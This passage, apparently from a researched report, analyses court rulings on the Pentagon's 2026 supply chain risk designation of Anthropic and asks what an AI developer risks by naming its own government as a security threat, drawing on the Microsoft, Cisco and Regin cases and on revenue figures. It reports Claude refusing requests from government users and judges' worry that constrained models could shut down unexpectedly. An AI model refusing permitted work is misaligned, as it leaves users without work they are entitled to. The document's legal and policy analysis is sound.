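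Lin objected to the penalties the government had added to an ordinary decision not to buy. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything, and both sides accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI suppliers and lawfully end its contracts.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had shown some of its thinking in April, when it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

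Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their reading of the 2018 act goes roughly as follows:

1. Congress defined the risk as coming from "any person", so the supplier need not be an enemy.
2. The act covers someone who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function.
3. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users on more than one occasion.
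4. Anthropic therefore manipulates Claude's function, whatever its reasons for doing so.

The majority accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It used the same reasoning to answer Anthropic's point that it had no kill switch, since the company shapes each new version of its models through training and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. Reuters quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

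The third step is weaker than it sounds, because the refusals Lin discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using Claude Gov. But the majority needed only a risk that a military model would also refuse, and no developer can rule that out.

The two courts also reached different conclusions about similar procedural duties. Both statutes require the Pentagon to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found no sign that it had considered any, while the majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. The majority also held that any error in giving notice was harmless, because the Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider.

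The majority rejected the free speech claim because it found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large award in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally rejected the term. The majority considered Hegseth's insults a poor guide to whether the action was lawful, and read the post as a complaint about the contract.

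The D.C. Circuit did not overrule Lin, whose decisions are appealed to a different court. It said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower wording of § 3252. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot rely on the § 3252 designation, and the wider bans on dealing with Anthropic remain blocked.

### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

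Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the 2018 act did not cover Anthropic. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", Bloomberg Government reported. In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it. Congress listed it after sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she read it as referring to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant the act to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

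Henderson also wrote that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated itself. She did not decide the free speech question, because her reading of the statute was enough to settle the case.

In a related criticism, Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat from the one in the majority's ruling, which relied on a dictionary for key parts. The strongest reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary" in the earlier statute, and the change in wording must reflect a change in meaning. But that change is weaker evidence of what "manipulate" means, because any person, including an ordinary American supplier, could also commit sabotage.

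On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit cases. One possible conflict is with an August case in which the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have given Hesai, a Chinese company, a chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company.

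Leon Panetta, a former secretary of defense and CIA director, was among those who urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would grant a rehearing. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch. These cases make a rehearing plausible, but they don't show how often the full court let similar rulings stand.

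### Did the Pentagon punish speech or a refusal?

Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned in almost the same way but disagreed about what had provoked the government. Lin concluded that it was the public criticism, because the usage limits had been in place for two years without any punishment. The majority attributed it to the refusal, because Anthropic had spoken publicly about AI safety for years without any punishment.

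Amodei's statement of February 26 both rejected the contract term and explained to the public why. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, describes Anthropic's claim as being about punishment for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its views, a phrase that covers both the public explanation and the refusal. Michael's memorandum also treats the two together, listing the usage limits and the press coverage as successive reasons why the risk grew.

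Hegseth's ultimatum is good evidence for the majority's view. He issued it two days before Amodei's statement, and he tied the designation to whether Anthropic accepted the term. The ultimatum already included the threat to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from the Pentagon's partners. But the dispute had been in the news for weeks by then, and the tone of the later posts suggests the publicity had angered officials.

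The courts were also reviewing different government actions. The majority had to explain only the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude in its own supply chain, and Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is a natural explanation for that. Lin also had to explain why the government told agencies with no military role to drop Anthropic and told defense contractors to stop all business with it. No contract term required these broader orders, which suggests that officials wanted to make an example of the company. They could have wanted to do so because it refused, rather than because it refused publicly.

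If the refusal alone caused the government's response, developers can learn little from Anthropic's experience about the danger of publishing a threat model that names their government as a possible intruder. The danger is greater if the publicity contributed, because government lawyers told Lin that criticism in the press was a reason they could no longer trust Anthropic's models.

### What may a contractor say, and what may it restrict?

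The Supreme Court set out the basic rule on contractors' speech in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and publicly criticized its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment can protect independent contractors, much as it protects public employees, when the government ends a contract because of their speech.

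To claim this protection, a contractor has to show that it spoke about a matter of public concern and that the speech was a substantial or motivating reason for losing the work. The government can still win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its legitimate interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. The Court did not decide whether the rule protects a bidder with no existing relationship with the government.

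Lin thought this more forgiving test did not apply to Anthropic's case because the government had gone far beyond managing its own contracts, but she found that Anthropic would win under it anyway. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. The lawyer would not answer yes or no, although *Umbehr* makes a yes hard to defend.

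A supplier has no comparable right to make the government accept limits on a product. Such limits are legal and common, as an article in Tech Policy Press notes, but a customer can reject them and buy elsewhere. The article calls Anthropic's position "reverse regulation" and argues that private companies should not use their leverage to settle basic questions about privacy and national security. That is a good reason for Congress to write the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but a weaker one for punishing a supplier that declines to sell, since the Pentagon had other suppliers and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

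Suppose Fernhill AI, the invented developer, supplies the Pentagon and publishes a threat model that lists American intelligence agencies among its possible attackers. The threat model is speech, almost certainly about a matter of public concern. If the Pentagon ended the contract because of it, Fernhill could sue under *Umbehr*.

Fernhill would have difficulty proving that an agency let its contract expire because of something the company said. Anthropic could cite angry public posts and a memorandum that complained about its press coverage, and it still failed to persuade the D.C. Circuit that speech was the cause. An agency that let Fernhill's contract expire without comment would leave much less evidence. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the decision could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. CCIA, a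 technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling has also left contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

Suppose Fernhill says nothing and strengthens the security of its own research cluster. This doesn't change how the Pentagon's copy of the model works, so it seems unlikely to meet even the majority's broad definition of a supply chain risk. The First Amendment doesn't apply here, but Fernhill has little need for its protection.

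Defending the copy that the Pentagon already holds is much riskier. Fernhill could encrypt those weights and keep the key, so that nobody at the Pentagon could copy or retrain the model. But whoever controls the key can also stop the model from running, so Fernhill would have the power that Michael wrongly attributed to Anthropic. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, it would not matter that Fernhill only wanted to prevent theft. The Pentagon could plausibly call the arrangement a supply chain risk unless Fernhill gave the military control of the key, which would defeat much of the purpose of encrypting the weights.

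## Have other suppliers named their own government as an attacker, and what did it cost them?

In 2014, Cisco, a large American maker of networking equipment, publicly accused the US government of overreaching after leaked documents indicated that the NSA had tampered with its products. Microsoft had come close to naming the government as an attacker a few months earlier. Both companies kept selling to federal agencies. Security firms that found a spying tool probably built by Western agencies mostly protected their customers against it but kept quiet about it for years.

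### Microsoft and "some governments"

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about American and British surveillance. Some of the press reports that followed alleged that governments were secretly collecting customers' data as it traveled between technology companies' data centers. On December 4, Brad Smith, then Microsoft's general counsel, responded in *Protecting customer data from government snooping* that such snooping might now be an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's usual term for state-backed hackers (Smith, 2013).

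Smith never mentioned the United States or the NSA. He referred to "some governments", discussed what would follow if the allegations were true, and said Microsoft had "no direct evidence" of unauthorized government access to customer data. Few readers can have doubted that he mainly meant the US government, especially as he ended by saying he wanted to live in a country "protected by the Constitution". But Microsoft could still say that it had not accused any particular government.

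Microsoft was much more specific about its defenses. It promised to encrypt customers' content by default on its way to and from the company, and also to encrypt it between data centers and in storage. It also adopted perfect forward secrecy, a method that uses temporary keys so that someone who steals a long-term key can't use it to unlock traffic recorded earlier. Microsoft expected to finish encrypting data in transit by the end of 2014.

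Smith also promised that Microsoft would tell business and government customers about legal orders for their data, go to court against gag orders that prevented this, and object where it could to demands for content stored in another country. He wanted governments to use "legal process rather than technological brute force". Microsoft therefore accepted that its government could demand data through the courts, but treated secret collection as an attack.

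The Pentagon later gave Microsoft some of its largest technology contracts. In October 2019 it chose the company for JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, which it canceled in 2021. In December 2022 Microsoft became one of four companies sharing up to $9 billion of work under the replacement program. Smith's post hadn't made Microsoft unacceptable as a supplier. But the JEDI award came almost six years after the post, under a different president, so these contracts don't show whether Microsoft lost smaller ones in the meantime.

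### Cisco and the intercepted routers

Cisco had more direct evidence that its government was interfering with its business. In May 2014 a book based on Snowden's documents included photographs that appeared to show NSA staff working on Cisco equipment. CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* (2015) reports that the NSA intercepted equipment bound for customers outside the United States, inserted surveillance tools at secret workshops, then repackaged it and sent it on. In a June 2010 document, the NSA described these operations as some of the most productive that its hacking unit carried out.

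*Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a later extract from the documents, which describes one implant that contacted the NSA after several months and gave it a way to explore the customer's network. *In Letter to Obama, Cisco CEO Complains About NSA Allegations* (Hesseldahl, 2014) noted that nobody had independently verified the photographs and that Cisco was not said to have cooperated.

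The Cisco case is more relevant to an AI developer's security planners than that of Crypto AG, which the CIA secretly co-owned, because Cisco was an independent American company and the NSA apparently tampered with its products without its consent. But the agency was targeting Cisco's foreign customers, and the documents don't describe a break-in at Cisco or the theft of its designs.

Cisco was blunter than Microsoft. In a May 13 blog post, the company criticized "actions by the US Government that in Cisco's eyes have overreached" (reproduced in Hi-Network's *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy*, 2014). Two days later its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Barack Obama asking for new standards of conduct for surveillance. "We simply cannot operate this way," he wrote, according to *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* (Scuiletti, 2014). But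 he still described the interceptions as allegations that might be true.

Chambers had a strong commercial reason to complain. SecurityWeek's *Cisco's John Chambers Complains to Obama Over NSA's Spying Practices* reports the argument that the spying was hurting American technology firms' business overseas. In November 2013, Cisco had already expressed concern about its own foreign sales, according to Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA*. Silence would also have been risky once the photographs were public, because a foreign buyer might have taken it as a sign that Cisco was helping the NSA.

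Cisco's best-known countermeasure became public in March 2015, when its security chief, John Stewart, spoke on a panel in Melbourne. The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) reported that Cisco "will" ship equipment to vacant addresses under false identities for its most sensitive customers, while CIO reported that it had already shipped equipment to unrelated addresses. Stewart's quoted remarks in The Register mention only an address with no connection to the customer, so the empty houses may be the journalist's interpretation. Neither article gives the number of shipments.

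The method assumes that the NSA intercepts only packages going to selected targets. If the agency can't tell which router is going to the target, it has to open far more of them. Stewart said this would make interception harder but admitted that it couldn't guarantee protection. Some worried customers preferred to pick up their equipment from a distributor themselves. When asked whether Cisco had ever found strange hardware in its products, Stewart said it couldn't, because only the NSA would know for sure.

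An executive at Cisco, a federal supplier, was thus openly discussing a defense against an agency of the company's own government. Cisco has remained a major supplier of networking equipment to that government, and there is no public sign that officials punished it. It could still have lost contracts as a result without anyone outside the government knowing.

### Regin: protection without publicity

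Regin is a spying tool that infected phone companies, governments and research institutes in several countries. The Intercept (2014) linked it to British and American operations against the Belgian phone company Belgacom and the European Union. The case is useful because security companies had a professional duty to stop the tool but could choose whether to talk about it.

Antivirus companies had begun stopping Regin years before anyone published a report on it. Microsoft added it to its malware encyclopedia on March 9, 2011, without a summary or technical description. Schneier (2014), in *Antivirus Companies Should Be More Open About Their Government Malware Discoveries*, found that the Finnish company F-Secure had also begun detecting and removing it that year. The American company Symantec had protected its customers since 2013 and studied Regin for about a year before describing it publicly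 on November 23, 2014. According to Schneier, Symantec published then because it knew The Intercept was about to do so.

| Company | Home country | First known contact with Regin | Whom its staff publicly suspected | Reported reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | Finland | Early 2009 | The US, Israel or the UK | Customers asked it not to discuss infections |
| Fox-IT | Netherlands | Cleaning up Belgacom's network, after June 2013 | The US and the UK | It did not want to interfere with NSA or GCHQ operations |
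| Symantec | United States | 2013 at the latest | No country | None reported |

F-Secure's account suggests a more innocent explanation for part of the delay. In *The Regin Espionage Toolkit*, Antti (2014) writes that the company first encountered Regin as a single malicious driver on a customer's server that kept crashing. The driver turned out to be one component of a much larger system, and the scale of the operation became evident only in 2013 and 2014, as F-Secure analyzed later versions. Schneier also guessed that the companies had wanted a complete picture before going public, but he didn't consider this a good enough excuse.

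Fox-IT's explanation, as Schneier recounts it, is the most striking because it refers directly to the intelligence agencies. Fox-IT's cofounder, Ronald Prins, had analyzed the malware and read the leaked documents. When The Intercept published its report, he said, "I'm convinced Regin is used by British and American intelligence services."

Fox-IT and F-Secure weren't American companies, so they weren't protecting their own country's spies by staying silent. Their silence may have reflected respect for an ally's operations or for a client's privacy. Symantec is the closest match to an American AI developer. One of its engineers told the German broadcaster DW in an interview that there was no proof or clear indication of which country was responsible (DW, *Symantec*).

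That may have been an honest judgment, as attribution is difficult and Prins had worked inside Belgacom's network. But F-Secure wrote that it did not think the malware came from Russia or China. Its chief research officer, Mikko Hypponen, went further and pointed to the United States, Israel or the United Kingdom, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Regin' stealth malware has been spying on governments for years*. He based this partly on the absence of known infections in the US, Canada or the UK. Symantec could have drawn the same inference. With only one American company and two European ones to compare, we can't tell whether nationality, customers or ordinary caution explains the difference.

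The companies still protected their customers while they said nothing about Regin, because their software was removing it. People who used other products, or who might have changed their habits if they had known, did not get that benefit.

### How agencies might punish a company that talks

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade (2016), then a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky, argues in *The ethics and perils of APT research* that an intelligence agency sees a public report on its spying as an attack on its operation. He writes that officials may retaliate against the company that published it. They may "dangle" its government contracts in front of it, unsettle its partnerships with other firms, or use well-placed insinuations to shut it out of whole markets. They may also threaten an employee's security clearance or residence permit.

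Guerrero-Saade writes that companies drop sensitive investigations, even ones their customers requested, under pressure from government institutions with no obvious connection to the case. A company that gives in leaves no report for outsiders to notice. Pauli (2015) gives a starker summary of the same researcher's claims, in which agencies had harassed researchers, excluded them from tenders and in some cases had them deported.

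Guerrero-Saade had inside experience of this work, but the paper names no punished company and gives no figures. Much of it concerns companies that expose a foreign government, a situation in which national loyalty and diplomatic tension add to the danger. The paper is good evidence that people in the industry feared retaliation, but much weaker evidence of how often it happened. It also explains why an AI developer should not be too reassured by the lack of any visible penalty for Cisco or Microsoft.

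Guerrero-Saade recommended that companies stop publishing such reports and negotiate with the agencies instead. A company could offer them business, information or a lower risk of exposure in return for being left alone. An AI developer that followed this advice would have good relations with the NSA and would leave the agency out of its public threat model.

### What the counts of threat reports show

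In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) looked for evidence that customers influence what security companies publish. They collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centers. They found the reports on the organizations' websites and in community-run collections, then coded each one for its victims, location and suspected attacker.

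The main question was whether companies neglect attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, who can't afford expensive protection. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed such attacks, and 22 made them the main subject. Eight covered the targeted use of commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments.

The suspected attackers also differed. Commercial reports attributed attacks on civil society to a country 40 times, and 35 of those attributions (88%) were to China (18), Russia (11) or Iran (six). The independent centers attributed only six campaigns to those three countries and another 11 to governments that never appeared in the commercial reports, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

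Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to revenue. They regard public reports largely as advertising for private reports and protection services, which companies sell mainly to governments, armed forces and large corporations. Companies therefore write about attackers those buyers already fear. The researchers call this "omission rather than commission" because they think companies focus on lucrative topics and don't actively suppress the others.

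One of their case studies supports this. Five commercial reports described the hacking group Tropic Trooper, and none mentioned that it also targeted Tibetan activists. Yet one listed an internet domain with "tibetnews" in its name among the technical evidence, and another cited research on the group's attacks on Tibetans, so at least some of the companies had clues about this targeting.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish that customers caused the pattern. They also didn't compare companies that had government contracts with companies that didn't, or follow any company before and after its first contract. Either comparison would be much more relevant to AI developers. None of the attributions, from companies or independent centers, named the United States. If American agencies had often attacked civil society and only commercial pressure had hidden it, the independent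 centers should have found some cases.

A larger count shows the same imbalance among attacks of every kind. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) combined three public collections into 1,509 unique reports from 2014 to 2023 and used language models to extract the victims and other details. China was the suspected origin of 232 cases, Russia of 229 and Iran of 125. The reports described 62 Chinese campaigns against the United States, 31 times as many as in the other direction, which implies two American campaigns against China.

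This ratio compares only attacks that someone detected, attributed and published, though Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues interpret it as the number of attacks each country carried out. It would be surprising if American agencies had spied on China only twice in ten years. Researchers suspect an American group of running the longest campaign in the data, which lasted almost five years. This is consistent with American operations being harder to detect, though a single case can't establish it.

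The sources of the reports are also evidence that pressure from American customers doesn't explain the whole gap. Many of the reports came from Kaspersky and the Japanese company Trend Micro, and Kaspersky had little reason to protect the NSA's reputation. Stealth probably explains a good part of the gap, but the two counts aren't enough to determine how much of the rest comes from commercial pressure.

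### How similar are AI developers?

Microsoft and Cisco could point to the Snowden documents, which had already exposed most of what they accused the government of. AI developers have no comparable leak about the theft of model weights. If Fernhill AI listed the NSA among its attackers today, it would have to argue from the agency's capabilities and from older cases such as the intercepted routers. Officials could more easily call the listing an insult, and foreign customers would have less reason to demand it.

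Microsoft and Cisco were also not alone. Scuiletti lists seven technology firms, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, that jointly called for surveillance reform in December 2013. The Next Web described Microsoft at the time as only the latest company to strengthen its security. The government could not have punished them all without falling out with much of the American technology industry during a public argument about the NSA. The first leading AI developer to name the US government as an intruder would not have other developers beside it.

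The government also depended on these companies' products, which would have made retaliation harder. Replacing Microsoft's software or Cisco's equipment across the Pentagon would have taken years and disrupted ordinary work. Claude was much easier to replace because OpenAI and xAI had models that could do similar jobs. A developer with a clearly better model would have more protection, though perhaps only until its competitors caught up.

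Microsoft and Cisco objected to what the NSA did to their customers' data and equipment, but they didn't tell the Pentagon how it could use their products. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over limits Anthropic set on how its products could be used. A developer that only described the NSA as a possible intruder would be acting more like Cisco did in 2014, which should make AI developers less worried. But Cisco was writing to an administration already under pressure to restrain surveillance, and Pentagon officials in 2026 counted public criticism among their reasons for distrusting a supplier.

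## Can a military supplier afford to name its own government as a threat?

The Pentagon's 2025 awards are worth at most about 0.2% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, so either company could afford to lose its award. A developer that named the US government as a potential intruder would have more to lose if officials turned its other customers, cloud hosts or investors against it. Officials tried something close to that with Anthropic in 2026, though in response to its limits on military use of Claude and not to a threat model. Anthropic's annualized revenue still grew almost sixfold between February and October.

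### How much money comes from the Pentagon?

OpenAI's award now runs for two years, to June 2027. If the Pentagon paid OpenAI and Anthropic the full $200 million ceiling each over two years, it would spend a combined $200 million a year. Benjamin Todd, a writer who scored recent AI forecasts, put the two companies' combined annualized revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) at $100 billion by July 2026. The awards would equal 0.2% of that revenue.

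Even that share is probably too high, because the Pentagon had committed only about 1% of OpenAI's contract ceiling by spring 2026. It has since ended its contracts with Anthropic, according to Particle News.

But the awards include neither sales through contractors such as Palantir nor OpenAI's 2026 agreement for classified work. Anthropic's executives gave fuller figures in court declarations in March 2026, which The Standard summarized in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, expected to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. Anthropic had expected its whole public sector business to bring in more than $500 million a year.

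| Government business | Yearly value | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's award, paid in full | $100 million | OpenAI's $10 billion, June 2025 | 1% |
| Both awards, paid in full | $200 million | Both companies' $100 billion, July 2026 | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million | Anthropic's $14 billion, February 2026 | About 1% |
| Anthropic's expected public sector business | Over $500 million | Anthropic's $14 billion, February 2026 | About 4% |
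| Anthropic's expected public sector business | Over $500 million | Anthropic's $81 billion, October 2026 | About 0.6% |

The $10 billion figure for OpenAI comes from Breaking Defense, and the $81 billion figure for Anthropic comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic was taking in about $220 million in revenue a day, more than the ceiling on its entire Pentagon award.

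A developer might also care about future government sales. Ramasamy said Anthropic's public sector run rate had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company had projected multiple billions of dollars from these sales within five years. But commercial sales grew so quickly in 2026 that even a few billion dollars would be a small share of Anthropic's revenue.

### What Anthropic told the court it would lose

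Anthropic's executives described some losses that had already begun and others that they only feared.

| Business affected | Amount | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A partner's project for the Food and Drug Administration | Over $100 million in anticipated revenue | The partner had switched to a rival's model |
| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted |
| One customer's contract | $15 million | Paused |
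| A financial technology company's contract | $10 million | The customer had cut it to $5 million |
| Sales to defense contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | 50% to 100% of that revenue | Feared |
| All of Anthropic's 2026 revenue | "Multiple billions" of dollars | Feared |

The four specific cases add up to about $300 million, and most of that was business Anthropic hoped to win or keep. More than 100 business customers had also contacted the company with what its chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, called "deep fear, confusion and doubt".

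Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, adjusted the estimate of multiple billions for the chance that each customer would take a "maximal reading" of the government's orders. Hegseth took the widest reading when he ordered contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in March that most legal experts thought the statute didn't support that order. A cautious contractor might have dropped Claude anyway to avoid an argument with the Pentagon.

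Anthropic had reason to emphasize the worst case because it was asking Judge Rita Lin for an urgent order. At a hearing the day after it sued, it told her that billions in 2026 revenue were at stake, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on March 26, about four weeks after Hegseth's announcement. The executives were predicting what would happen if the government's actions stood, but the most damaging actions mostly did not stand.

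### What happened to the business afterward

Anthropic's revenue run rate was roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion in July 2026, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that it rose by another $10 billion in October and that the number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year reached 11,900. Weiss Ratings cautions that Anthropic may count some cloud-partner sales in full where its competitors count only their own share, which would make its revenue look larger next to theirs.

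Anthropic's actual revenue also grew, to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to CNBC figures quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, but *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to spending on computing.

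Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, gives mainly commercial explanations: customers disliked some of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and demand may be seasonal. It doesn't list the dispute with the Pentagon as a cause.

In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in business. This can be true even though revenue rose. If Anthropic had lost $3 billion in sales by the end of September, its nine-month revenue would have been about $36 billion without the designation instead of $33 billion, and an outsider could easily miss that difference amid such rapid growth.

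A shortage of computing power may have limited the damage. Particle News reports that customer demand had strained Anthropic's supply. A company that can't meet demand can sell some of the capacity a departing customer would have used to someone else.

Rao had also feared that investors would lose confidence and that raising money would become more expensive. In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion. In November it raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The underwriters then bought additional shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic (2026)). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan (2026)) reports that the shares closed that much higher on their first day, while US stock indexes were at seven-month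 lows. The dispute clearly didn't keep investors away, though they might have paid more without it.

### What else could the government do?

The government can hurt an AI developer much more than it would by canceling its contracts. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases as of its November filing, nearly all for computing. It rents capacity from Amazon and Google, which also sell to the Pentagon. If Hegseth's order to contractors had survived and officials had applied it literally, Amazon and Google might have had to choose between Anthropic and the military. Anthropic could replace a lost bank or defense contractor, but it could not quickly replace them.

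Export controls can also interrupt sales to all customers. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June, and that the company disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. Commerce later lifted the restrictions. While Anthropic was sending senior technical staff to Washington to argue against them, Hegseth boasted online that the Pentagon had kicked the company out "forever", Fortune (2026) reported. His post shows continuing hostility at the Pentagon, but doesn't establish that Commerce acted because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

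A government could even take control of the company's board, and then it would not need to steal the weights. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that two special classes of shares largely control Anthropic but have no claim on its profits. One lets a trust choose most of the board, and the other gives the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The government might seize only those shares and argue that it owed far less than the $1.4 trillion the company hoped to be worth. Porcaro thinks this is unlikely soon and that courts might be skeptical, but he mentions Anthropic getting on the government's "bad side again" as one possible trigger.

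In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors about many of these dangers, including material revenue losses from the government's actions and further measures like the export restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company thought customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, and lists nationalization among the political risks. Anthropic also warned that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

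This is the closest a leading developer has come to naming its own government as a threat, though Anthropic was describing a threat to its business, not an attempt to break into its systems. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose material risks, so they have a good answer if an official complains. A developer that considered an intrusion by the US government a material risk could give the same answer. None of the press accounts mentions such a warning, but the risk section is about 94 pages long and most of it received no coverage.

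### Do foreign customers make silence expensive?

A foreign customer could have three separate worries about an American AI supplier: US courts or agencies might demand the customer's data, Washington might cut off its service, or an intelligence agency might break in. The June export restrictions showed that a cutoff was a real danger, and Anthropic would have had to disable the models even if it had named the NSA in its threat model.

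American cloud companies have mostly responded to the first two worries. In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised to go to court if any government ordered the company to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But that June Anton Carniaux, the head of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's approval. He added that this had not happened so far.

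Carniaux's answer did not end Microsoft's business in France, but some European governments have acted on similar concerns. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, for instance, has been replacing Microsoft's office software with open-source programs to depend less on foreign suppliers. However, a state choosing an email system has more alternatives than a company that wants the best AI model.

A published threat model that included US agencies might reassure such a buyer about covert intrusion. Encryption with customer-held keys would probably reassure the buyer more, since it offers some protection against both intruders and legal demands. The developer could sell it without saying whom it was meant to keep out. So a developer that stays silent about US agencies, unlike Microsoft and Cisco after the Snowden leaks, loses little with foreign customers if it has good defenses to show them.

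### What do employees object to?

Employees have repeatedly protested military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a court brief.

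These protests can hurt companies that compete so hard for researchers, but they were about what the military would do with the technology. Kalinowski objected to surveillance of Americans and to lethal weapons without human authorization. No comparable public campaign has asked a developer to list American intelligence agencies as possible intruders. An employee who fears government surveillance might well support such a listing, but a company worried about losing that employee would do more to keep them by refusing a contract term.

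The protests also had a limited effect on sales. Google later returned to military work, and OpenAI kept its Pentagon agreement after Kalinowski left.

### Four responses and what they cost

A supplier that worries about its own government can respond in four main ways, and developers have already tried three of them. The table orders the four by how much business each would probably put at risk.

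| Response | Who has tried it | What followed | Business at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden quietly | OpenAI and Anthropic | No known objection from the Pentagon | Almost none |
| Describe attackers by ability alone | Google DeepMind, with RAND's levels; Anthropic, with "top-tier states" | Google kept its Pentagon work; Anthropic had already lost most of its own | Almost none |
| Name the US government in a threat model | No leading AI developer | Unknown | Probably the government contracts, with a small chance of much more |
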